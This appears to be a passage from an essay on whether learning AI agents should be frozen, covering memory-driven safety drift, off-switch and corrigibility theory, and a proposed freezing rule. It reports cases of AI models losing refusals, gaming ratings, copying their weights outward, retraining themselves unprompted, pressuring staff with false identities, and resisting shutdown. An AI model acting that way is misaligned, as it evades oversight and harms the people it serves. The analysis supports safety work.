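Freezing the weights would have prevented all the changes described so far, but behaviour can also change while the weights stay fixed, as Shao and colleagues found in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and wrote down the strategies that had helped. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4 per cent with its notes available. The share of requests that ended in working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

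*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test. Seven models built up memories from harmless tasks, either in a web browser or in a simulated household, and then faced harmful ones. All seven carried out more of the harmful tasks than before on all three safety tests. Some of the increases were small, but 21 increases in 21 comparisons are unlikely to be due to chance.

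The notes also made the agents' instructions longer, and models sometimes behave worse with longer input. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by replacing the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful browser tasks that five of the agents carried out.

| Model | No memory | With memory | Extra text of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
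| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The extra text made little difference, so the content of the notes must have caused most of the change. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour, and found that the notes mostly described how to complete tasks and contained very little about when to stop. Most workplace notes would be similar, since people usually write down how they solved a problem. Giving the agent more notes at a time made it less safe, although each note was harmless by itself.

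Part of the change was greater competence. In the household tests, 18 to 39 per cent of the switches happened because the agent had learned the correct format for its commands from the notes. Before that, it might have attempted the harmful task and failed. This explanation is less worrying than a loss of caution, but the harm to someone whose records are deleted is the same.

The harm usually appeared early and did not fade. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline. Zhao and colleagues also saw the effect with memories they had filled beforehand and then frozen, so freezing an agent's memory does not undo the effect of what the agent has already stored.

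A single memory can also change behaviour abruptly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B and tested it every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that the agent had recently given a customer an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

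In a separate experiment, the researchers wrote deliberately misleading memories for 40 situations in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one, memories of past cases had taught a medical assistant that reassurance pleased patients, and it then told somebody who had been shot to breathe deeply. Several leading models, including GPT-5, put ratings ahead of people's interests in more than 60 per cent of cases, but never did so without the memories. The experiment doesn't show how often real work would produce such memories.

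Each study used its own tests, so we cannot tell from the figures whether changes to weights or to memory cause more drift. But a fall of 45 percentage points in refusals is large enough that safety rules should account for it. The coding agent would have counted as unchanged under a rule that froze only the weights.

### Tools, workflows and self-retraining

Some agents write small programs to help with later tasks. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks in which a tool written for the first task could be dangerous in the second. For instance, an agent might write a program to unpack compressed files, then use it on a file designed to overwrite part of the system. The agents acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average. This figure measures how often agents write or use tools carelessly, and it doesn't show that the agents became less cautious.

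A better before-and-after comparison comes from a system that redesigned its own workflow, the order in which it calls the model and combines the answers. Over 20 rounds of coding tasks, it searched for the workflow that scored best, which turned out to be one that asked for three answers and picked one. The model's weights did not change, but the share of harmful requests the system refused fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. This was partly because it tended to pick the most detailed answer, and the most detailed malicious code is often the most harmful.

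A system deployed with fixed weights may still change. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 report from the AI security company Irregular, describes coding agents that retrained and replaced the model they ran on during routine maintenance, without being instructed to. A firm that wants to keep a system's weights fixed therefore has to control who and what can write to them.

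### Two products that changed in public

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn from conversations with young people. Microsoft had first tested it with groups of users. Within hours of the release, people were deliberately feeding it abuse, and it began to post racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft took it offline in less than a day and apologised. It could delete the posts, but not the copies people had made. Tay is weaker evidence about learning than its reputation as a machine corrupted by its users suggests, because users could also tell it to repeat whatever they typed.

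The clearest recent case is OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had made other changes, including to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The users' ratings probably made the shift larger, because people sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

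The new version mostly did well in OpenAI's tests before release, and a small group of users liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and decided to go ahead. Yet the company had already published rules against its models flattering people. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for a company to release a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted.

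The release began on 24 April. By Sunday the 27th OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback worked because OpenAI had kept the old version and could restore it for everyone, but it could not withdraw the answers people had already received. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of weekly ChatGPT users at the time at 500 million, though not all of them would have used the new version. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a Bloomberg report in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. Someone who really was ill might have acted on such an answer before the rollback, and so might someone the model had encouraged to leave a job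 or stop a treatment. Restoring old weights also does not remove anything that ChatGPT has saved to a user's memory in the meantime.

OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o on users' reactions, then froze the weights, tested the model and released it, so the model was not learning while it talked to people. The update would have satisfied a simple rule that developers must freeze and test a model before release. OpenAI later rolled the update back, which was easy because the weights were frozen, but its tests had not covered the behaviour that changed.

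### Can learning change a system's values?

The experiments so far measured behaviour. A more serious worry is that learning could change a system's goals. The system might then behave well in every test that resembled its old work and badly elsewhere. The LessWrong post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes three ways this could happen, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

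When a system learns after release, its developers no longer choose the tasks it learns from, so they lose control over what it generalises from its training. This is the best-supported way that learning in use can change behaviour. Qi and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues all found that what a system learns from one kind of task can affect its behaviour in quite different ones. It is less clear whether the systems' values changed. The closest evidence is that strengthening one of the patterns resembling characters in GPT-4o changed the model's answers on many subjects at once.

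The second route is "value systematization", in which a system that thinks about its values comes to treat them as examples of some simpler principle. People do this when they start from ordinary moral intuitions and become utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on total welfare. The result might be an improvement, such as caring more about animals, or it might be appalling, such as concluding that killing everyone would end suffering. New beliefs about the world could have a similar effect. An AI system that cared about conscious beings might decide that consciousness doesn't exist and then have to work out what, if anything, still mattered.

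The post supports this second route with arguments and human examples, but no experiment. *What Happens When a Model Thinks It Is AGI?* provides evidence for a small part of it. The researchers fine-tuned models to claim that they were artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. GPT-4.1's preferences and actions then changed, and in one test it tried to copy its weights to an outside server, while the comparison model did not. In two other models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference from the comparison models was not very large. So a new belief about itself can sometimes change what a model does. But these models got the belief from training, and nobody has yet shown a deployed system reaching such a belief by reflection and then acting on it.

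The third route is that values spread from one copy of a system to another through shared memory or shared updates. The post cites the researcher Alex Mallen's argument that values concerned with long-term influence are the most likely to spread, because a system that holds them has a reason to pass them on. Two cases offer some indirect evidence. Certain chatbot characters have persuaded users to post instructions online that let other people call up the same character, and during OpenAI's security tests, its agents left notes that later agents used. However, the chatbots passed on a manner of speaking and the agents passed on useful information, rather than lasting goals.

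All three routes would be more dangerous if developers could neither read what a system had learned nor limit how far it moved from the version they tested. Memories in plain text are easier to inspect and delete, but they are much easier to copy than a set of weights, so they could spread a bad idea more easily.

### Where safe behaviour survived

Learning doesn't always make a system less safe. The model that Fallah and colleagues trained on its own conversations became much better at following its operator's rules. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on correct advice caused no emergent misalignment. The effect on safety seems to depend heavily on what the system learns from and on what its developers do to preserve what it learned earlier.

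Mixing old examples into later updates is one of the simplest protections. In the driving experiment, Li and colleagues stored 512 examples from each completed group and reused them this way. The Diffusion Planner then lost only one of the 48 drives it had originally passed, and gained two. PlanTF still lost nine and gained five, so the method can preserve one system's behaviour better than another's.

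Adding safety examples to ordinary training has a similar, limited effect. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca data raised its rate of harmful replies from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent. When Qi and colleagues mixed in 250 safety examples, the rate was 21.8 per cent, and using 1,000 was no better. Developers can also choose the ordinary examples more carefully. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found that the examples which change a model's weights most cause the most safety drift, and that a model can still learn its task from the others. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that limiting changes to the weights isn't enough, and that developers should also limit changes to the activations.

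Memories are easier to adjust, but adjusting them fixes the problem no more completely. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its notes as references and decide for itself each time. Refusals rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4. Zhao and colleagues let agents keep memories of requests they had refused, which made them safer but also led them to refuse harmless requests. An office agent with such memories might leave many expired records in place, which would be a nuisance but do little lasting damage.

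A model that has learned bad behaviour can be repaired quickly. Wang and colleagues retrained the version of GPT-4o that had become malicious after training on insecure code, and 120 examples of secure code were enough to make its misaligned answers almost disappear. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, although the resulting model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels even after longer training. Shao and colleagues had less success with a model that had trained itself on coding problems. Extra safety training raised its share of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent.

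Wang and colleagues knew what was wrong with their model before they repaired it, but the owners of a system in use would have to discover the problem first. A change in the system's activations might give them some warning. In the experiments that mixed good and bad data, the activation pattern for the toxic character became stronger when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, while the model's answers still passed every test of misalignment.

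## Whether waiting to learn more is a reason to freeze

Because people can postpone an irreversible action but can't undo it, it seems sensible to wait until they know more, whether or not learning makes a system less safe. Economists have worked out when the benefits of such a delay outweigh its drawbacks. Their argument is often a good reason to postpone the action, but it supports freezing the system only under certain conditions. If the system is learning what people want, freezing it at the wrong moment can make it more dangerous.

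### The value of keeping a choice open

The argument began with decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of a wilderness whose value to people was still uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who leave a forest standing can still fell it next year, but they can't undo the felling. A planner who replaces every uncertain benefit with its average ignores this difference, and Henry proved that he will make irreversible decisions too often, even if he is indifferent to risk.

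The extra value of waiting is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to permanently delete an old archive. There is a 60 per cent chance that the archive is useless, in which case deleting it is worth 10. Otherwise it contains records that somebody will need, and deleting it means a loss of 14. The firm can also wait a month, at a loss of 1.

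| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 14 | 0.4 |
| Wait, learn the truth, delete only if the archive is useless | 0.6 × 10 − 1 | 5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then delete | 0.4 − 1 | −0.6 |

A firm that considered only deleting now or never deleting would delete, because the expected gain of 0.4 is positive. But waiting is much better if somebody finds out what the archive contains. That information is worth 5.6, because it lets the firm avoid a 40 per cent chance of losing 14.

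Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book on investment under uncertainty applies similar reasoning to companies. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) explains that a company can't recover the money it spends on most investments but can often postpone them. If it invests now, it gives up the chance to learn more about prices and costs first. Traeger's *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014) explains that Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value measures what learning is worth to someone who waits, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value measures the net gain from waiting. For the archive, the quasi-option value is 5.6 and the net gain is 5 − 0.4 = 4.6. The difference is the loss from delaying, which Mensink and Requate's *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (2003) treats as a separate component. Anyone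 who defends a freeze by pointing to the value of information still has to subtract that loss.

### Who learns during the delay

The argument requires delaying the deletion while somebody learns more, but it doesn't require the system to stop learning. If the office agent spent the month sorting the archive and noting which records staff asked for, it might discover that some of them mattered. Freezing the agent, including its memory, would prevent that. If nobody else looked at the archive either, the firm would have exchanged an option worth 5 for one worth −0.6.

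A freeze is more useful when the doubt is about the agent. The firm may have clear rules about what to delete but not know whether the agent follows them. Testers then have to find out, and a freeze keeps their results from going out of date before the firm uses them. But if nobody tests the frozen agent, the firm accepts a delay and gains nothing from it.

Waiting can be the better choice even if the tests miss most faults. Suppose the agent has a 40 per cent chance of being faulty and is otherwise sound, with the same gains and losses as before. The testers never reject a sound agent, and they detect a faulty one with probability q. Waiting is then worth 5.6q − 0.6, which is better than deleting at once if q is above about 18 per cent. Waiting is worth 2.2 if the test finds half of all faults, but if it finds only a tenth, deleting at once is better than waiting a month. OpenAI had no release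 test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, so q was probably close to zero for that fault.

These two kinds of learning can happen in sequence, as the freeze-first position already allows. The agent can study the archive before its owners freeze and test the agent. Quasi-option value never justifies a permanent freeze, because once the firm knows what it needs to know, waiting another month costs another 1 and teaches it nothing useful.

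### When waiting is the wrong choice

Waiting can do more harm than good. In the archive example, waiting a month is better than deleting at once only if the loss from the delay is less than 5.6. For a patient with a fast-moving infection, the harm from an hour's delay could easily outweigh the value of the information.

Inaction may also be irreversible. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that thieves will copy the archive during the month, causing a permanent loss of 25. The expected value of waiting falls from 5 to 0, so the firm should delete the archive now.

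Sometimes people can learn only by acting, as when a doctor has to give a patient a drug to find out how the patient responds. Waiting then has the value of −0.6 in the table, and a small trial may be the best choice even though it is also irreversible. Suppose the archive consists of 100 similar boxes, and deleting one would show within the month whether the others matter. Deleting one box, waiting, and deleting the other 99 only if they prove useless is worth about 4.94. Hanemann found in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) that some conclusions about option value need changing when people can choose how much to develop, rather than only all or nothing.

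A trial doesn't help if even one mistake is unacceptable, as with a lethal strike, or if mistakes take years to come to light, as wrong deletions often do. A firm with 100 boxes of records might delete one as a trial, hear no complaints for a month, and conclude too soon that the other 99 are safe to delete.

The preference for waiting also depends on how people compare the present with the future. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, concludes that this preference holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. But it can fail if people are very reluctant to accept less now for more later.

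### The off-switch game

A system may be uncertain about what people want as well as about the facts. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when such a system would let people stop it. A system with a fixed goal usually has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve the goal once switched off.

In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The robot wants to make the result as good as possible for the human, but it doesn't know U. It can act immediately and bypass the off switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off. A rational human lets it go ahead only if U is at least 0. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two choices, is

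Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) ≥ 0

where E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. Δ can't be negative, because the human blocks the harmful actions and allows the rest. If the robot believes that the action could be either good or bad, Δ is greater than zero and the robot does best by waiting.

For the archive, Δ is 6 − 0.4 = 5.6, which equals the quasi-option value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. The human's answer provides information, as the month of research does, but in the game that information is free.

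The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) explains this with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. At first, Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice will say yes 60 per cent of the time, and the booking will then be worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

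The table adds a case in which Rob is certain. Its last column gives the error rate above which Rob would do better not to ask, where an error is hearing "yes" as "no" or "no" as "yes".

| Rob's belief about the booking | Book without asking | Ask first | Errors at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| Anything from −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
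| Exactly 40 | 40 | 40 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot that is certain of the human's preferences will find it best to wait only if the human is perfectly rational. Such a robot gains nothing by asking, so any chance of human error makes asking a bad choice. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also concludes that a robot that is certain should never defer to a human who makes mistakes.

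Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, give the exact threshold for one common model of human error. If the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

where β measures how prone the human is to mistakes. Suppose β is 5, so that the human chooses correctly about 88 per cent of the time when 10 is at stake, and the robot expects its action to be worth 10. With σ at 20, the threshold is 40 and the robot waits. If learning cuts σ to 5, the threshold falls to 2.5 and the robot acts without asking.

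This isn't always a fault. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. An assistant may also have information that its user lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has obtained code for deleting files. The assistant knows which version of the operating system the code is for, but only the user knows which version is installed. Code for the older version fails harmlessly on the newer one, while code for the newer version crashes the older one. If the assistant always asks first, the average payoff is 1. If it runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 1.75.

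An agent that learns in use may gain much more of this private information. Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant that knows everything the user knows doesn't need to defer. Not deferring is good for the user if the assistant is right about what it knows, as their model assumes. But an office agent could wrongly conclude that it knows everything the staff know, and so stop asking them.

Neth also points out that an agent might not value information. Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one may avoid evidence because the evidence could mislead it. Designers who want a cautious agent might choose such a theory, which would weaken the agent's reason to ask.

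### Confident and wrong

Suppose the office agent spends its first weeks working for a manager who is clearing a full disk. It becomes nearly certain that the firm values free space over old records, and its developers then freeze it. A clerk's objection to a deletion can no longer change the agent's estimate. The agent also has little reason to wait for objections, because it expects them to be mistakes. If it had kept learning, a few weeks with the legal department might have made it less certain.

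*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent has a reason to avoid human override when it treats its goal as settled and sees human intervention as interference that can't correct it. A freeze could put a system in this position. More learning doesn't always solve this problem, because the mistake may be in how the system learns.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, illustrates this with a robot that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which and advises the robot. But one robot in ten has a programming error, a plus sign in place of a minus, which makes the −50 look like 54. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, since it expects to gain at least 2. It therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of all games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. No game can yield more than 2,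 so the human loses on average however good the advice is.

Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot is still uncertain whether its action is worth 2 or 54, and both are more than the 0 it would get for switching off. Uncertainty makes a robot defer only if the robot considers it possible that the action is harmful.

Carey then supposes that engineers hard-code the robot to stop on command. The human can order the safe action and stop any robot that disobeys, which gives an average gain of 0.9. But a faulty robot may find a route on which the switch doesn't work. If the engineers reward the robot for switching off, even a robot without faults will switch itself off when nobody wants it to. They could instead give the robot a reward equal to whatever it expected to lose by stopping. That works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding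 it brings some small benefit, such as spare parts from the switch.

Another of Carey's examples concerns a proposal by other researchers that a robot should follow the human's orders for a trial period and take over only if its model had predicted them accurately. Carey imagines a robot whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same. It predicts every order correctly, passes the trial, and then takes the bad action every time. An office agent that recorded both archiving and deleting as "removal" could pass a test in the same way.

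### Fully updated deference

An agent programmed without error might still choose to learn what people want before it lets them switch it off. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts a debate about it between Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

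Suppose an agent has two equally likely theories of what people want, and a plan that suits one theory is worthless under the other. If it guesses, it can expect half of the achievable value. If it lets people switch it off and pursue their own aims, it might expect 70 per cent, so it prefers shutdown to guessing. But it could get 100 per cent by refusing to switch off, studying people until it knows which theory is right, and then acting. The economists' argument for waiting therefore gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, which it sees as the irreversible step.

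People might be content with the result if one of the theories is correct, but the danger is that both are wrong. In the post's example, the agent believes that people want the universe filled with paperclips and is uncertain only about the colour. It resists shutdown, learns that they like red, and fills the universe with red paperclips. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged a related limit. In their game, the robot's only source of information is the human's use of the switch. They wrote that a robot with other sources might have a reason to disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

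Russell replied that the agent in this example could be so wrong only if its designers had initially given the truth zero probability. An agent with broad enough beliefs would continue to be careful, ask permission and observe. People might object to being observed, so the agent would ask about that too, unless observing was certain to be harmless. Russell added that a small error might not matter. If the agent's final estimate gave people 99.9 per cent of what the true one would, they would probably still be far better off than through their own efforts.

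Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops exploring when it no longer expects further learning to be worthwhile, which can happen long before the agent is certain. It can also foresee that moment and protect itself in advance. Yudkowsky believes that every learning rule anyone can now state would lead an agent to something far from what people value, and that the agent wouldn't let people correct it.

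The post concludes that the disagreement depends on whether an AI system could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct. Carey's sign error is a small example of such a model. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes a deeper possibility, that people have no single consistent set of preferences to discover. An agent designed to learn which preferences people have can't represent that possibility. People's behaviour may also reveal less than the agent needs. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a robot helping somebody arrange blocks sees a move that suits two different goals equally well, so it can't infer the right goal from the move even if the person is perfectly rational.

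Russell's reply is convincing for an agent whose beliefs include the truth, but nobody can yet check whether a system that deals with everything people care about meets that condition. The problem therefore gives some support to freezing, because a learner that will eventually stop deferring might be safer if its developers stopped its learning while it still had doubts.

### Freezing the estimate or the uncertainty

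Much then depends on whether developers freeze an agent's best estimate or its whole range of beliefs, including how unsure it is. In the archive example, an agent with a frozen estimate stores only the number 0.4. Because this is positive, it deletes the archive and has no reason to ask anyone first. An agent with frozen uncertainty still assigns a 40 per cent chance to a loss of 14, so it gains 5.6 by letting a rational member of staff decide. It only needs to treat the decision as evidence of what people want, and doesn't need to learn anything from the answer.

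An ordinary test might not distinguish these two agents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if an agent can't learn more about its goal, replacing its range of beliefs with their average doesn't change its behaviour. Both agents would delete the archive if the test gave them nobody to ask, and they would act differently only when a person was available to stop them.

A rule should preserve the agent's uncertainty. A fully frozen agent with doubts also has less reason to resist shutdown so that it can study people, because it couldn't use what it found. It can benefit from their knowledge only by letting them decide. Freezing loses this advantage if the agent can write to its own memory or train a successor.

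An agent whose uncertainty is frozen would keep asking for permission, however often staff approved the same kind of deletion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most valuable when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified, and that one with too little confidence was ineffective. The agent's estimate therefore has to change from time to time. Each new version should be no more confident about irreversible actions than its record justifies, and staff should check that it still defers to them when they object.

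For language models, this is more a goal than a specification. Neth observes that nothing in their design obviously corresponds to the decision rules in these theorems, so developers can't just read off a model's uncertainty and fix it. They can test whether a model stops when people object, especially when it seems confident. A firm that uses several agents should test them together, because Agrawal and colleagues proved that agents that would each wait for approval when acting alone may stop waiting when their actions affect one another.

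An off switch should work whether or not the agent has doubts. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The agent must also have no reason to remove it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can meet all the usual conditions for accepting correction in every setting it considers, and proposes giving safety objectives of this kind strict priority over the agent's task. With such a switch, staff could stop the office agent from deleting the archive even if the agent was certain that they wanted it gone.

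## How a freezing rule could be written

A one-sentence freezing rule could forbid the office agent from permanently deleting a record unless somebody has tested that exact version of the agent and the approval is still valid. It is harder to decide which other actions the rule should cover, what "exact version" includes and when an approval runs out.

### Actions that need a frozen version

The rule would work better if it covered only actions that nobody can undo in time and that could seriously harm someone, inside the firm or outside it. If it covered every irreversible action, the agent would need a tested, frozen version just to send an email, because an email can't be undone once someone has read it. For the office agent, the narrower rule would cover permanent deletions, large payments and any change to the backups. The agent could go on filing, searching and drafting while it learned.

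The firm should write this list before the agent starts work. An action should need approval until somebody has classified it. Otherwise a new tool would be exempt because it was new.

### What has to stay fixed

A freezing rule has to freeze the agent's memory, instructions, tools and permissions as well as its weights. Shao and colleagues found that an agent's notes alone can make it much less likely to refuse harmful requests. The rule should also freeze the software around the model, which made a large difference in OpenAI's follow-up test.

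Some information has to stay current, however. If the list of records under court order froze with everything else, the agent could delete a record that a court protected yesterday. The rule should fix how the agent decides but let it read up-to-date facts. If someone adds a generalization to the list, such as "records from the Leeds branch are usually safe to delete", the agent has a new rule that nobody has tested. The firm can prevent this by limiting each entry to a record number and a yes or no.

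An agent can also pick up habits during a long session. Starting each batch of deletions in a new session, from the approved state, would limit this.

### Proving that nothing has changed

The firm can check the agent's state with a cryptographic fingerprint. A standard program called a hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, which serves as the fingerprint. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single character in the file gives a completely different one. Hash functions are designed so that nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same fingerprint.

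After the tests, the testers would compute a fingerprint of the agent's weights, memory, instructions, tool list and settings, and store it where the agent cannot change it. A small separate program, the gateway, would hold the only password for permanent deletion. Before using the password, the gateway would recompute the fingerprint and delete nothing if it differed from the stored one.

Checking the weights of a 200-gigabyte model would take 100 seconds at two gigabytes a second. That is acceptable once a day but too slow before every deletion. The gateway could check the weights when the model starts, lock them against changes, and then check only the much smaller memory and instruction files before each deletion. It should also start the model from the file it has just checked, because a service such as CLaaS can load new weights into a running system while the file on disk stays the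 same.

A matching fingerprint proves that this is the version the testers approved, but not that their tests were good. Many firms could not compute the fingerprint because they use models that run on a supplier's computers. The supplier would have to certify that the model had not changed, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that there is little transparency about how often suppliers update their models. Wilf-Townsend raises the possibility that people will instead run individually trained models on their own computers. The supplier could not check those models.

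### How long an approval lasts

An approval should end on a set date, because the office will change even if the agent stays the same. The hospital models that Kopanitsa studied became unreliable within months, although nobody had altered them. The approval should end earlier if the firm replaces its database, the law on keeping records changes, or the agent makes a serious mistake. It could also end after a set number of deletions. If the true rate of wrong deletions is below 1 in 1,000, a limit of 1,000 deletions keeps the expected number of wrong ones below one per approval.

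The rule needs an exception for emergencies, such as when thieves are copying the archive and the approval ran out the day before. The safest exception is to have an authorised member of staff delete the archive instead of the agent. If there is too much for a person to do, the version whose approval has just expired is a better choice than one that has never passed a test. The firm should name in advance who may grant an exception, and choose someone who isn't judged on how much work the agent gets through. Each exception should cover one action and lapse within hours, and somebody else should review it afterwards. No AI system should be able to grant one. In AISI's incident, an agent used false identities to press a person for approval, and an agent could do the same to get an emergency exception.

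A dosing system may have only seconds to act, which is too little time to reach anyone. Its exceptions to the freezing rule therefore have to be part of the original approval, for example as a tested emergency response with a maximum dose.

### One copy learns and another acts

A firm can let its agent keep learning under this rule by running two copies. The learning copy files records, takes corrections and suggests deletions, but it cannot use the gateway. The acting copy is an earlier snapshot of the learning copy and has passed the tests. It can send deletion requests to the gateway, but neither copy can change the acting copy's memory.

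Suppose that in March the learning copy suggests deleting a ten-year-old payroll file. A clerk rejects the suggestion because former employees may need such files to claim their pensions. The learning copy writes a note to keep payroll files, and a log records the note and the correction that led to it. Later that month, staff accept several suggestions to delete duplicate customer records. The learning copy concludes that two records with the same name and postcode are duplicates, and writes that down too.

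On 1 April the firm saves a snapshot of the learning copy and tests it on 3,000 old records for which staff have confirmed the right answer. The snapshot keeps every payroll file but fails the test because it deletes the record of a woman who shares a name and address with her mother. Staff use the log to find the note about duplicates, add date of birth to it, and test a new snapshot on 3,000 different records. This one makes no wrong deletions, so the records manager approves its fingerprint until 1 May.

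The next day the learning copy sends the acting copy a list of 400 record numbers. It sends no reasons, because a persuasive explanation could pass an untested lesson to the acting copy. The acting copy examines each record itself and approves 390 for deletion. The gateway checks the fingerprint, the date and the number of deletions so far, then hides the 390 records for 30 days before erasing them.

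With this arrangement, new caution takes effect immediately. Once the learning copy learns to keep payroll files, it stops suggesting them for deletion, so the acting copy won't delete them. If the learning copy learns to delete more, the acting copy still applies the old standard until a new snapshot passes. The learning copy should also recheck its earlier suggestions just before the acting copy uses them.

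Too much caution in the learning copy does the office little harm, but in a dosing system it could lead to a patient's death, so the arrangement is much less suitable there. The two copies also began as the same model and may have the same blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent reviewers.

### The retesting burden

To be 95 per cent confident that a version makes fewer than 1 wrong deletion in 1,000, a firm needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If it replaced the acting copy every five hours, as Cursor does with its coding model, it would need about 14,400 trials a day. At five minutes per trial, 50 test copies would have to run day and night. The office would also soon run out of fresh records with confirmed answers.

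Some good versions would also fail. The table compares the original test with a longer one that allows one error. A version with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing either test.

| True rate of wrong deletions | Passes 3,000 trials with no errors | Passes 4,750 trials with at most one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 37% | 53% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 92% |
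| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 99.9% |

A version ten times better than the rule requires would fail the shorter test about a quarter of the time. The longer test rejects far fewer good versions but needs over 50% more trials.

Frequent testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass. If every new version wrongly deleted 1 record in 1,000 and the firm tested one every five hours, at least one would more likely than not pass within three days. The rule should therefore require a longer test after each failure.

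The two-copy arrangement avoids most of this work. The learning copy can update itself every five hours while the firm tests one snapshot a month, which takes about 100 trials a day on average if the first snapshot passes. A snapshot can pass the test and still make more errors than many firms would accept. At 50 deletions a day, an error rate just under 1 in 1,000 means about one wrong deletion every 20 working days, so the firm would still need the 30-day delay before erasure.

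### What cheaper checks would miss

The firm could run the new snapshot and the approved version on the same 3,000 recent records and have staff review only those on which the two versions disagree, so nobody would need to know the right answers in advance. If the versions never disagreed, the firm could be 95 per cent confident that they differ on fewer than 1 in 1,000 such records, and therefore that the new version makes at most 1 more error per 1,000 records than the old one. The check would miss errors that both versions make and errors on kinds of records too rare to appear in the sample.

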